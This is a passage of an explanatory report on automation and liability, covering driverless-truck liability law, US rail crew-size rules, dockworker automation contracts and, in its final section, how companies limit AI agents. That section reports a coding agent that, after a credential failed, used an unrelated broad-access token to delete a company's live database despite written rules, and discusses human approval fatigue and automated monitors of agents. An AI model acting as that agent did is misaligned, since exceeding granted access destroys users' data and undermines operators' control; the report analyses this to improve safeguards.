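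Texas courts haven't settled how far product liability applies here. It normally covers companies that put a product on the market, but Aurora sold a delivery rather than a truck. If the courts decide it doesn't apply, the family will have to prove negligence. A 2021 Texas law also lets a trucking company that accepts responsibility for its driver keep much of the evidence about hiring and training out of the first part of a trial. It isn't clear how that protection applies to a company with no driver.

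Under Aurora's second model, "Driver as a Service", customers buy and maintain the trucks and subscribe to the driving software. Existing customers intend to switch to it in 2027, according to Trucking Dive. The family would probably sue both Aurora and the carrier, and the carrier's insurer might well pay first because the carrier runs the truck.

But the carrier may have sent the truck down an approved route and done nothing wrong. If a dirty sensor caused the crash, Aurora can say that the carrier's mechanics should have cleaned it, and the carrier can say that the software should have detected the problem and stopped the truck. Their contract can specify who reimburses whom, but the family can still sue either of them.

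How a jury divides the blame also affects whether the family gets its money. In Texas, each defendant normally pays only its own share, but one that is more than half responsible may have to pay the whole award and then recover the rest from the others. The table applies this rule to a $10 million award.

| Jury's division of blame | Most Aurora could owe the family | Most the carrier could owe | Most the truck maker could owe |
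|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora 60%, carrier 30%, truck maker 10% | $10 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Aurora 40%, carrier 40%, truck maker 20% | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million |

In the second case, if the carrier has only the minimum insurance and no other assets, the family loses $3.25 million. The first business model has no separate carrier, so this loss is less likely.

The subscription model could soon become the usual one. *Aurora's Driverless Trucks on Pace for 2027 Expansion Target* (Welch, 2026) reports that Aurora has told investors supplier problems will delay its 200th truck until February 2027. The company still aims to have 1,000 trucks on the road by the end of 2027 and 30,000 by the end of 2030, and it plans for its customers to own the fleets.

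### Laws that name somebody in advance

Several governments have tried to spare victims this kind of dispute. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, already in force according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026), makes the insurer pay when an officially listed automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the software developer. Under such a law, the electrician's family would not have to prove a software defect.

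The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable for how the vehicle drives. This company will usually be the manufacturer or software developer. Each authorisation must identify the features that allow the vehicle to pass the Act's self-driving test. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a person in the vehicle while it drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the authorised entity is primarily responsible instead. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

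Most of this isn't in force yet. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the whole Act into effect in 2027, and the law firm Burges Salmon's *Accelerating automated vehicles* suggests a wider rollout could follow in the second half of that year. Permits for driverless passenger services came first, in May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). That month the government also opened applications for a pilot scheme, which covers taxi and bus services but not freight. In September, ministers were still consulting on the safety principles behind the self-driving test. The draft principles would require vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a vehicle to the British public as "driverless" or "self-driving" unless the government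 has listed or authorised it.

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the person or company that runs it at its own expense, has to pay for injuries the vehicle causes even if the keeper is not at fault. The 2021 law on driverless vehicles kept that rule. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million if the automated system was driving, twice the usual amount. The law also gives duties to the manufacturer and to a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve a manoeuvre or shut the vehicle down remotely. The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too. If Aurora's subscription model operated in Germany, the carrier would probably be the keeper and have to pay first, even if the software was at fault.

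The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against the developer. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including software supplied as an online service. The manufacturer stays liable for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. These rules would resolve much of the uncertainty over product liability in the Texas example. But the directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so the owner of a destroyed truckload would need another kind of claim.

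American states have mostly dealt with traffic tickets and insurance. Texas's 2017 law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but only for traffic violations. That rule could be hard to apply when a customer owns the truck and subscribes to Aurora's software. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. Neither law specifies who compensates a victim. Thirty-eight states have rules on the liability insurance these vehicles need. The required minimum ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

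### Does liability hold driverless vehicles back?

Fear of lawsuits is probably not the main obstacle, since the available evidence suggests that insurers neither refuse to cover driverless vehicles nor charge far more for them. PYMNTS reports that Allianz Partners will provide fleet and product liability insurance for Waymo's launches in London and Munich. Aurora's finance chief, David Maday, told analysts in July 2026 that the company was getting "really good rates" per truck, though he gave no figures. Aurora also reported no material losses from legal claims in the first half of 2026.

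The insurer Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50 percent less per mile when the car's Full Self-Driving feature is on. The feature's standard version requires a person to supervise it, so the discount is weak evidence of what it would cost to insure an empty vehicle.

Aurora's annual report, reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, warns investors that insurance may be inadequate or "prohibitively expensive", and that insurers might abandon the whole industry because of one company's actions. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these reports, so the warning is weak evidence of a problem today. But the second risk is real, because a competitor's serious crash could raise Aurora's premiums even if Aurora's own record was clean.

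A rough calculation shows how large the cost might be. Suppose a driverless truck causes crashes as often as the human drivers in the earlier safety comparison, which gave 0.0086 fatal crashes and 0.18 injury crashes per million miles. If a fatal crash costs $10 million and an injury crash $200,000, claims come to

0.0086 × $10 million + 0.18 × $200,000 = $122,000 per million miles,

or about 12 cents a mile. The costs per crash are assumptions. Even if they doubled, the total would be far below the 90 cents a mile assumed earlier for a driver's pay and benefits. A truck that was twice as safe would save about 6 cents a mile.

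The margin is tighter for a carrier that subscribes. Aurora is aiming for a fee of at least 85 cents a mile, which would leave the carrier only about 5 cents a mile of the wages it saves. Most of its gain would have to come from running the truck for more hours. The carrier could reasonably refuse to sign a contract that also made it pay for software errors.

A single verdict can also far exceed the average. In 2018, a Texas jury awarded about $90 million against the trucking company Werner after a pickup skidded across an icy median into one of its trucks, killing a seven-year-old boy. The state's Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2025 because it found that the pickup's loss of control was the sole legal cause. In 2024, a St. Louis jury awarded $462 million against the trailer manufacturer Wabash over the deaths of two men whose car hit the back of one of its trailers. A judge later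 cut the total to about $120 million.

The jury blamed Werner mainly for how it trained and supervised its driver, so a company running driverless trucks would avoid that argument. But the Wabash case suggests that jurors can be just as angry with a company that designed the equipment. Aurora had more than $1 billion in cash and other liquid assets at the end of September 2026, according to Welch. It could survive one $120 million verdict, but a few would threaten it unless its insurance covered most of the cost.

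In Transport Topics' *Aurora* (2024), Aurora executive Zac Andreoni presents this as a reason to buy driverless trucks. The company has simulated real crashes that led to large judgments and says that in one of them its system would have stopped before hitting a pedestrian. Andreoni also expects the trucks' recordings to make claims cheaper by showing who was at fault. That is plausible when somebody else hits the truck, but if the truck detected a person and kept going, the same recordings would be the best evidence against Aurora.

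Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, gave safety as the reason for insisting on an observer and said that having a "driver in" seemed "like the smartest idea", according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Earns First Revenue in a Quarter of Milestones*. The decision is sometimes taken as a sign that manufacturers fear being sued. Liability may have been another reason, but Paccar has not said so. An observer who isn't supposed to touch the controls would do little to shift legal responsibility away from the manufacturer.

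Losing permission to operate can cost a company much more than compensating a victim. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion, though Cruise also had other problems.

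### Would it help to put all the liability in one place?

Some people argue that making one company liable speeds up deployment, because the company can estimate the cost and include it in its price. The argument is stronger for large fleets, whose crash costs are easier to predict. At the human rate used above, 200 trucks each covering 200,000 miles a year would cause a fatal crash about once every three years. The cost of a single crash could far exceed the company's budget in one year, then be followed by two years with no such cost. Thirty thousand trucks would cause about 52 fatal crashes a year, so the annual expense would be fairly predictable.

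A carrier with 500 subscribed trucks would still average less than one fatal crash a year. Aurora would see the crashes of every carrier that used its software, so it could estimate the risk better. Only Aurora could reduce much of that risk by fixing the software, and making it pay for crashes caused by software errors would give it a direct reason to do so. The carrier should still pay for crashes caused by poor maintenance, or it would have less reason to clean the sensors.

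Mines and AutoHaul fit this argument, since one company bears most of the risk and collects the savings. But that company also controls the site, so it is hard to tell how much the liability arrangement contributed. Comparing Britain and Texas is more informative. Britain decided in 2018 who initially compensates a victim, while Texas still leaves much of that question to the courts, yet Texas had driverless freight before Britain did.

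Texas has allowed companies to operate without a driver, while Britain is still writing the rules for doing so. Clear liability makes a driverless truck easier to insure and sell, but companies still need permission to run one.

### Why the person on board may take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had only limited control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

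The best-known court case followed the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. It had also programmed its own system to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

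Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to catch such errors. The investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

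Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the following year they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had some control, because the brakes worked and she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, as Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier, and she alone faced criminal charges. The case supports Elish's argument about blame more than it supports the idea that a safety driver saves a company money, since Uber still had to compensate the family.

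A driver who isn't an employee can bear more of the civil liability. In 2025, a Miami jury considered a fatal crash in which a Tesla owner reached for a dropped phone while using the company's Autopilot system. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on him and one-third on Tesla, but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

Keeping an employee at the wheel gives a trucking company little protection against lawsuits, because the company has to pay for that employee's mistakes. The software developer and the truck's manufacturer benefit more from having a driver on board, since they can blame the driver. An observer with no driving duties should be safer from prosecution than Vasquez was, if the company's written instructions match what it expects the observer to do in an emergency.

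## How do crew rules, labour agreements and public opinion keep staff on board?

A company that could run a vehicle without staff may still need regulators or unions to agree. In the United States, a federal rule requires two people on most freight trains, and a union contract requires operators for new yard cranes that could do much of the work automatically. Train crews, dockworkers and truck drivers defend such protections on safety grounds. They also have jobs to lose, but that doesn't settle whether their safety argument is sound.

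### Why most American freight trains carry two people

Train crews had shrunk by more than half long before the federal government set a minimum size. Average crews fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), an Eleventh Circuit appeals court ruling on the crew-size rule. The two who remain are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who leads the crew, manages the wagons, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. More recently, some smaller railways have begun running trains with only an engineer.

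In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Its only crew member had parked it for the night without setting enough handbrakes, and it rolled away with nobody on board. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, responded the next month by asking an advisory committee to review crew sizes. During the review, another oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire under control.

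Neither accident shows how many people a train needs. At Lac-Mégantic, a second person might have noticed that the train wasn't secure, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident. At Casselton, the two trains had crews of two and three. The extra people didn't prevent the collision, though they were useful afterwards.

The committee's working group failed to agree on any recommendations. In 2016, the FRA proposed a two-person minimum anyway, while acknowledging that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In 2019, it withdrew the proposal because it still lacked such statistics, and tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. Another federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, holding that the agency had in effect approved one-person crews nationwide without answering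 the safety concerns that most commenters had raised.

The FRA's final rule, issued in April 2024, requires trains to have at least two crew members on board unless the railway qualifies for an exception. Smaller railways that had run one-person trains for at least two years can continue, even with hazardous materials. They have to notify the FRA, adopt certain safety rules and fit an alerter, a device that sounds alarms and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. They can also start new one-person services under the same conditions if the trains carry no hazardous materials.

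The largest railways need the FRA's approval to run trains with one-person crews, as does any railway that wants to begin carrying hazardous materials with one person. The railway submits a risk assessment, the public has 60 days to comment, and the agency approves the plan if it is "as safe or safer" than using two people. It normally decides within 120 days. The process covers one-person crews, so it would not by itself let an American railway run trains with nobody on board, as AutoHaul does.

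### What is known about one-person crews

In 2019, the FRA said its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. It knew of no accident that a second crew member would have prevented, and thought one-person crews might have helped improve the railways' safety record.

By 2024, the agency still had no better statistics on crew size, so it reasoned from the risks instead. A second person can catch mistakes, set handbrakes and help if the engineer falls ill. Some freight trains had grown to almost three miles long, which made them harder to operate. Positive train control, an American form of automatic train protection (ATP), was new and sometimes failed. The rate of accidents caused by human error also rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022.

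The rise in accidents is weak support for the rule. Most trains already had two crew members in those years, so the rise mainly shows that two-person crews were having more accidents. It doesn't show that one-person crews would have had more accidents than two-person crews.

The public's comments were more useful. The FRA received about 13,500, and more than 98.5 percent supported the rule. A former engineer described trying to warn a young child on the track when the horn and bell failed. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and got the child's attention. Others described conductors helping to open road crossings that a stopped train had blocked, in one case for an ambulance. These accounts show that a second person can save lives, but not how often, or whether staff on the ground could sometimes do the same job.

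Accident counts are unlikely to settle the question. Suppose human error causes 0.5 accidents per million train-miles with two people on board and 0.6 with one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 860 million train-miles

with each size of crew. The accident rates are assumptions. A small railway running ten 50-mile trips a day covers about 180,000 miles a year, so a hundred such railways would need about 47 years.

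The result therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. In 2019, the FRA would not restrict one-person crews without evidence that they were dangerous, but in 2024 it decided that railways should show that these crews were safe.

### How the judges disagreed

Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The law requires the government to issue rail safety rules "as necessary". The railways argued that the phrase allowed only rules that were essential to safety. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, held that the law lets the agency judge when a rule is needed.

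The majority also held that an agency can act without conclusive statistics if it explains its reasoning, because waiting for them could mean waiting for crashes. Rosenbaum quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." She added that the railways had not produced evidence that crew size makes no difference.

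In her dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch objected that the FRA had reached opposite conclusions from largely the same research. She argued that the agency's evidence on longer trains came from a study covering 2008 to 2017, so it could not explain a change of mind after 2019. The majority replied that the 2019 withdrawal no longer counted as a policy because another court had thrown it out, and that the agency had in any case reasonably explained why it now gave the research more weight.

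They also disagreed about cost. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly in paperwork and equipment. It left out the wages of second crew members because the largest railways already employed them. Branch called this absurd because the rule stops those railways from saving those wages later. The majority answered that the law did not require such an estimate and that the agency might approve some one-person trains, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*.

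Branch is right about the economics. If no railway would have cut its crews, the rule adds nothing to wage costs but also prevents no accidents. If railways would have cut them, the rule could be expensive. Assuming they would have removed 10,000 conductors who each cost $120,000 a year, the rule costs them $1.2 billion a year. Preventing another disaster like Lac-Mégantic might still justify that cost, but the FRA never compared the two.

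The ruling leaves the rule in force. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposed the rule in court, expected next a request for all twelve of the court's judges to hear the case, and then an appeal to the Supreme Court.

Reuters reported that unions had campaigned for the rule, especially after a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. That train had three people on board, including a trainee, and derailed because a wheel bearing overheated. The accident therefore supports the case for better trackside detectors much more than the case for larger crews.

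The Trump administration defended the rule in court, although the FRA had withdrawn the earlier proposal during Trump's first term. BLET, the union for locomotive engineers, thanked the president but also wants Congress to require both a certified engineer and a certified conductor on each train. That law would protect both jobs directly, whereas the current rule lets a railway prove that one person is enough.

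### What the dockworkers' contract bars and permits

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts got their protection by bargaining with their employers. On 1 October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike from Maine to Texas. Fortune (2025) put their number at 45,000. After three days they suspended the strike in return for a 62 percent pay rise over six years, on condition that the two sides agreed on automation by 15 January 2025.

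The union broke off talks in November because employers were still asking for semi-automated equipment, as Angell reported in *Zero automation tolerance* (2024). In December, Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders and publicly opposed port automation, according to The Maritime Executive. The two sides reached a deal on 8 January, a week before the strike could have resumed.

The *Master Contract* between the union and the employers' alliance USMX runs until 30 September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment, and defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". The previous contract, agreed in 2018, used the same phrase, according to FreightWaves' *ILA*.

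Taken literally, the ban on terminals rules out very little, because even the most automated terminals need lashers on the ships. The ban on equipment matters more because it rules out automated guided vehicles.

The contract also bans remotely operated quay cranes at every port it covers, although several large foreign ports already have them. The ban can protect jobs even though a remotely operated crane still has an operator, because it is easier to ask someone in an office to handle several cranes.

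Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes the longshore contract as an expansion of existing protections against automation. According to the article, yard cranes at a semi-automated terminal in New Jersey move part of the way by themselves and operators lift and place containers by video, so the employer can assign several cranes to each person.

The contract lets terminals install more of these yard cranes and operate them remotely, but limits the savings. An operator must control the container's movement when a crane serves a ship or a road truck. Each new crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is handling ships and trucks at the same time. The contract leaves staffing to local negotiation when the terminal is handling only ships.

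A rough calculation shows what this could cost. Labor Notes reported that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes. If one person could otherwise handle four of them, the port would need nine operators at a time instead of 36. At the top basic wage of $54 an hour, which took effect in October 2026, the other 27 would cost

27 × $54 × 5,000 = $7.3 million a year.

The number of cranes per person and the 5,000 working hours are assumptions, and the figure leaves out overtime and benefits. The port could still benefit from denser stacking, but it would save much less on wages.

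Labor Notes also reported that employers had agreed to add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use. But the signed contract keeps the staffing of existing cranes as it was, at least at the national level.

Other new technology has to go through a set procedure. The employer must notify the union before buying it, explain the effects on safety and productivity, and propose staffing levels. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the remaining issues. Any it can't settle go to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days after the hearing ends. The process could take seven months, plus the hearing.

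The union can therefore delay most new technology and make it more expensive, but can't block it indefinitely. It can ask for an independent audit afterwards. An employer that broke the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, dockworkers may stop work.

Both sides could claim victory. The union's president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protections against automation". FreightWaves' *ILA, USMX reach contract agreement on automation, avoiding port strike* reported that employers had gained broader rights to use semi-automated yard cranes in return for jobs tied to each machine. Lloyd's List (2025) reported that employers had traded their demands on automation for new language on technology. The strike probably helped the union keep the outright bans, because employers had just experienced a shutdown of the whole coast. But it did not stop semi-automation,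 which the union had said it would never accept.

### Ports that traded jobs for automation

The same union once let arbitrators decide what employers should pay for a much bigger change. In the 1950s, shipping companies began using containers, which workers could pack far from the docks. This threatened most of the work of loading ships by hand. In 1960, an arbitration board ordered employers to pay into a fund for every ton in containers that the union's members had not packed. The rate was 35 cents a ton on conventional ships and $1 on those with the most space converted for containers.

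Employers on the East and Gulf coasts still pay two royalties of $1 a ton each to supplement dockworkers' wages, so a container with 10 tons of cargo brings in $20.

In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union agreed to let employers introduce machines in return for about $29 million over five and a half years, early retirement and a promise not to lay off its registered members. In 2008, it accepted fully automated terminals on condition that its members maintained the equipment. All three fully automated terminals in the United States are on the West Coast.

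Los Angeles and Long Beach also have enough traffic to justify the investment, so the contract doesn't fully explain their automation. But the same federal laws apply on both coasts, and only the West Coast union agreed to fully automated terminals.

A bargain like this protects existing workers better than future ones. According to S&P Global, the West Coast union negotiated a $70 million bonus and a set number of mechanics for automated terminals in 2023, but had less success offsetting its earlier concessions. Once a terminal has replaced its drivers, the union has fewer members there who can threaten to stop work.

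### The Teamsters' case against California

California banned automated heavy trucks for about a decade. The ban gave truck drivers, who had no crew-size rule or coastwide contract, stronger protection than either would have. The state lifted it in April 2026, and on 5 August the Teamsters asked a court in Alameda County to strike down the new rules.

In its lawsuit over California's plans for autonomous trucks, the union mainly argues that the motor vehicle department skipped a required economic study. The state requires a detailed study of any regulation with costs or benefits above $50 million in its first year. The department estimated the cost at $5.8 million and did not do the study. The union puts direct costs at almost $288 million and the total at almost $576 million, as Riquelmy reported in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. The union also argues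 that the department failed to consider the danger to other road users.

Much of the union's estimate is money that trucking companies would spend on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians. A legal challenge meant to protect drivers therefore depends on showing that driverless trucks would bring a lot of new business to California.

The department said the rules were unlikely to eliminate any jobs, while the union says driverless trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000. The department is probably right about the first year, when every truck under test still needs a safety driver. The union's fear is reasonable over 20 years, although its figure assumes that automation replaces almost every employed semi-truck driver in the state.

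If the union wins, the department could carry out the study and adopt the same rules again, but the delay could matter because a new governor takes office in January 2027. Teamsters (2026) reported that Xavier Becerra, then a candidate, had promised to reverse the rules if elected. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) described the lawsuit as a test of how the next governor would weigh labour's concerns against a technology industry priority.

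Writing for the R Street Institute, Mark Dalton (2026) calls the lawsuit obstructionist in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it*. That fairly describes its effect if it succeeds, but it doesn't answer the legal argument. If the department underestimated the cost, the public was entitled to the study.

The California rules the union wants to repeal are stricter than those in Texas. A company has to test its heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, then submit a safety case, according to Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks*. Five trucks that each covered 10,000 miles a month would need 10 months for each phase. By June 2026, Aurora had logged fewer driverless miles in total than one phase requires. The required mileage alone would still prove little about safety, so most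 of the evidence would have to come from the safety case.

### What passengers say they want

Public opinion can keep staff on board even when no rule or contract requires them, because railways don't want to frighten customers. R2DATO, the European project developing driverless trains, surveyed 519 Europeans about the grades of automation they preferred.

| Preferred grade | Who is on board | Share |
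|---|---|---|
| GoA2 | A driver, who watches the track | 36% |
| GoA3 | An attendant, who doesn't drive | 47% |
| GoA4 | No staff needed | 7% |

But 53 percent said they did not mind who drives the train. Since 83 percent chose a grade with staff on board, at least 36 percent of the sample must have wanted staff there without minding who drove. Many passengers seem to want someone on board who can help, rather than someone at the controls.

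If the 519 respondents were a random sample, the 47 percent would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. But people who agree to answer questions about automatic trains may not be typical, and the sample is too small for reliable comparisons between countries. Respondents could also say they preferred an attendant without having to pay for one, while a railway has to cover the expense through fares, subsidies or fewer trains.

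People's behaviour suggests much less concern, since passengers in dozens of cities use GoA4 metros every day. Many have no convenient alternative, so their use of these trains doesn't prove that they prefer them without staff. But if only 7 percent of people could tolerate such trains, operators would struggle to fill them. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people will accept once a service is running.

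Metros also differ from the trains R2DATO is working on. It is more sensible to want an attendant on a regional train, which may break down far from help.

Polls about trucks raise another difficulty because other road users can't choose whether to share a highway with a self-driving truck. The Teamsters cite a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. Most voters have never seen a driverless truck, so their views may change with experience or harden after one bad crash.

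### Protecting jobs or demanding proof?

One way to tell the two apart is to ask what evidence would allow an operator to use fewer people.

| Arrangement | What would allow fewer people | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US crew-size rule | Showing that one person is as safe as two | Federal regulator |
| Law that BLET wants | A change in the law | Congress |
| Dock contract, most new technology | Agreement on staffing or an arbitrator's decision | Union, employers or arbitrator |
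| Dock contract, remotely operated quay cranes | No exception before the contract ends in 2030 | Union and employers |
| California truck rules | Test miles and a safety case | State motor vehicle department |

Although unions campaigned for it, the crew-size rule mainly requires railways to prove that a smaller crew is safe. The FRA could make this impossible by insisting on accident statistics that nobody can collect. A fair test would have to accept other evidence, such as simulator trials, records of how often conductors catch errors, and response times for staff on the ground. The agency told the court that it still expects two-person crews to be the norm, so its first decisions on large railways will show whether they can get an exception in practice.

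The dockworkers' contract mainly protects jobs. Employers have to explain how new equipment affects safety, but a remotely operated quay crane would break the contract even if it had a perfect safety record. Remote operation might make operators safer, since they would no longer work in a cab high above the quay. The ban is therefore not evidence that the equipment is dangerous. That doesn't make the contract illegitimate, since wages and jobs are what unions bargain over, and employers signed it.

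The Teamsters' lawsuit is harder to classify because the union asks for studies of cost and safety but also calls driverless trucks an "existential threat" to its members' livelihoods, a concern that no safety study could resolve. Its demand for better evidence is still reasonable, because driverless trucks have covered too few miles to prove they are safe and developers have not disclosed how often remote staff help the trucks.

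Operators can address the demand for proof by publishing such data. A share of the savings might persuade truck drivers to give up their jobs, as it did dockworkers on the West Coast, but better data won't.

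## How are the operating limits of AI agents set today?

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task with limited human direction. The company using the agent can restrict its access, require a person to approve some of its actions, or tell it what not to do. Restricting access is the most reliable method, because people approve almost every request and agents don't always follow instructions.

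### What the limits cover

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop could set these limits:

| Limit on | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can look up orders and issue refunds, but not change prices | The software around the model offers it only those two tools |
| Data | It can read orders but not staff records | Its database account has no access to staff records |
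| Money | It can refund up to $1,000 a day | The payment system refuses anything above the cap |
| Contacts | It can email only the customer who placed the order | The mail system rejects other addresses |
| Running time | It stops after 10 minutes | The program running the agent ends the session |
| Actions needing approval | A person approves any refund above $50 | The payment system holds the refund until an employee releases it |

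Agents that write software are harder to restrict this way, because they have to run commands that nobody can list in advance. Developers often run these agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls which files and network addresses a program can reach. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the operating system enforces those boundaries.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes stricter limits for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, that can reach only the folders the user has shared. The user can also let Cowork edit files in a folder but not delete them. Anthropic chose these limits because most office workers can't judge whether a technical command is safe.

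To use other systems, an agent needs credentials, such as a password or an access token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, for a limited time. As a rule, employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

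After an agent makes a mistake, a log shows what it did, and rollback restores an earlier state, such as the previous version of a file. But nobody can roll back an email that a customer has already read, so IMDA treats reversibility as one of the main factors in assessing an agent's risk.

A company can also write a limit into the agent's instructions, such as "never delete customer data". The model will usually comply, but the instruction can't block a deletion if the model doesn't follow it. A database account without delete permission will reject the command whatever led the model to send it, much as ATP brakes a train whoever is driving. IMDA therefore advises companies to block access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

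### How an agent deleted a company's live data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential failed. It looked for another and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full access to the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live data, which took nine seconds.

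Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and the next morning rental firms couldn't find bookings for customers who were arriving. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Written instructions had not prevented the deletion. The rule Crane quotes prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A careful employee would have realised that deleting a database was worse. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because the model produced it afterwards.

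The missing limit was on the token. If the token had worked only for web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete anything else. Crane says Railway didn't offer tokens restricted in this way. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer narrower tokens, limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the company didn't make the right choice obvious. Even those tokens might not have been narrow enough, since the agent might still have been able to delete the live database with a token for the live project.

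A delay would also have helped. When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but when a program sent the delete command directly, the volume was erased at once. Railway now applies the delay to both kinds of deletion.

### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few important questions than to many small ones.

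In one experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests. Bainbridge had described a similar loss of attention in people monitoring reliable machines.

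Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Its figures imply the following split:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 937 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so the two checks together would have blocked 943. Routine approval by a person therefore added almost nothing to the automated check. Judging by the figures for plans, a person who saw only a few serious requests might do better.

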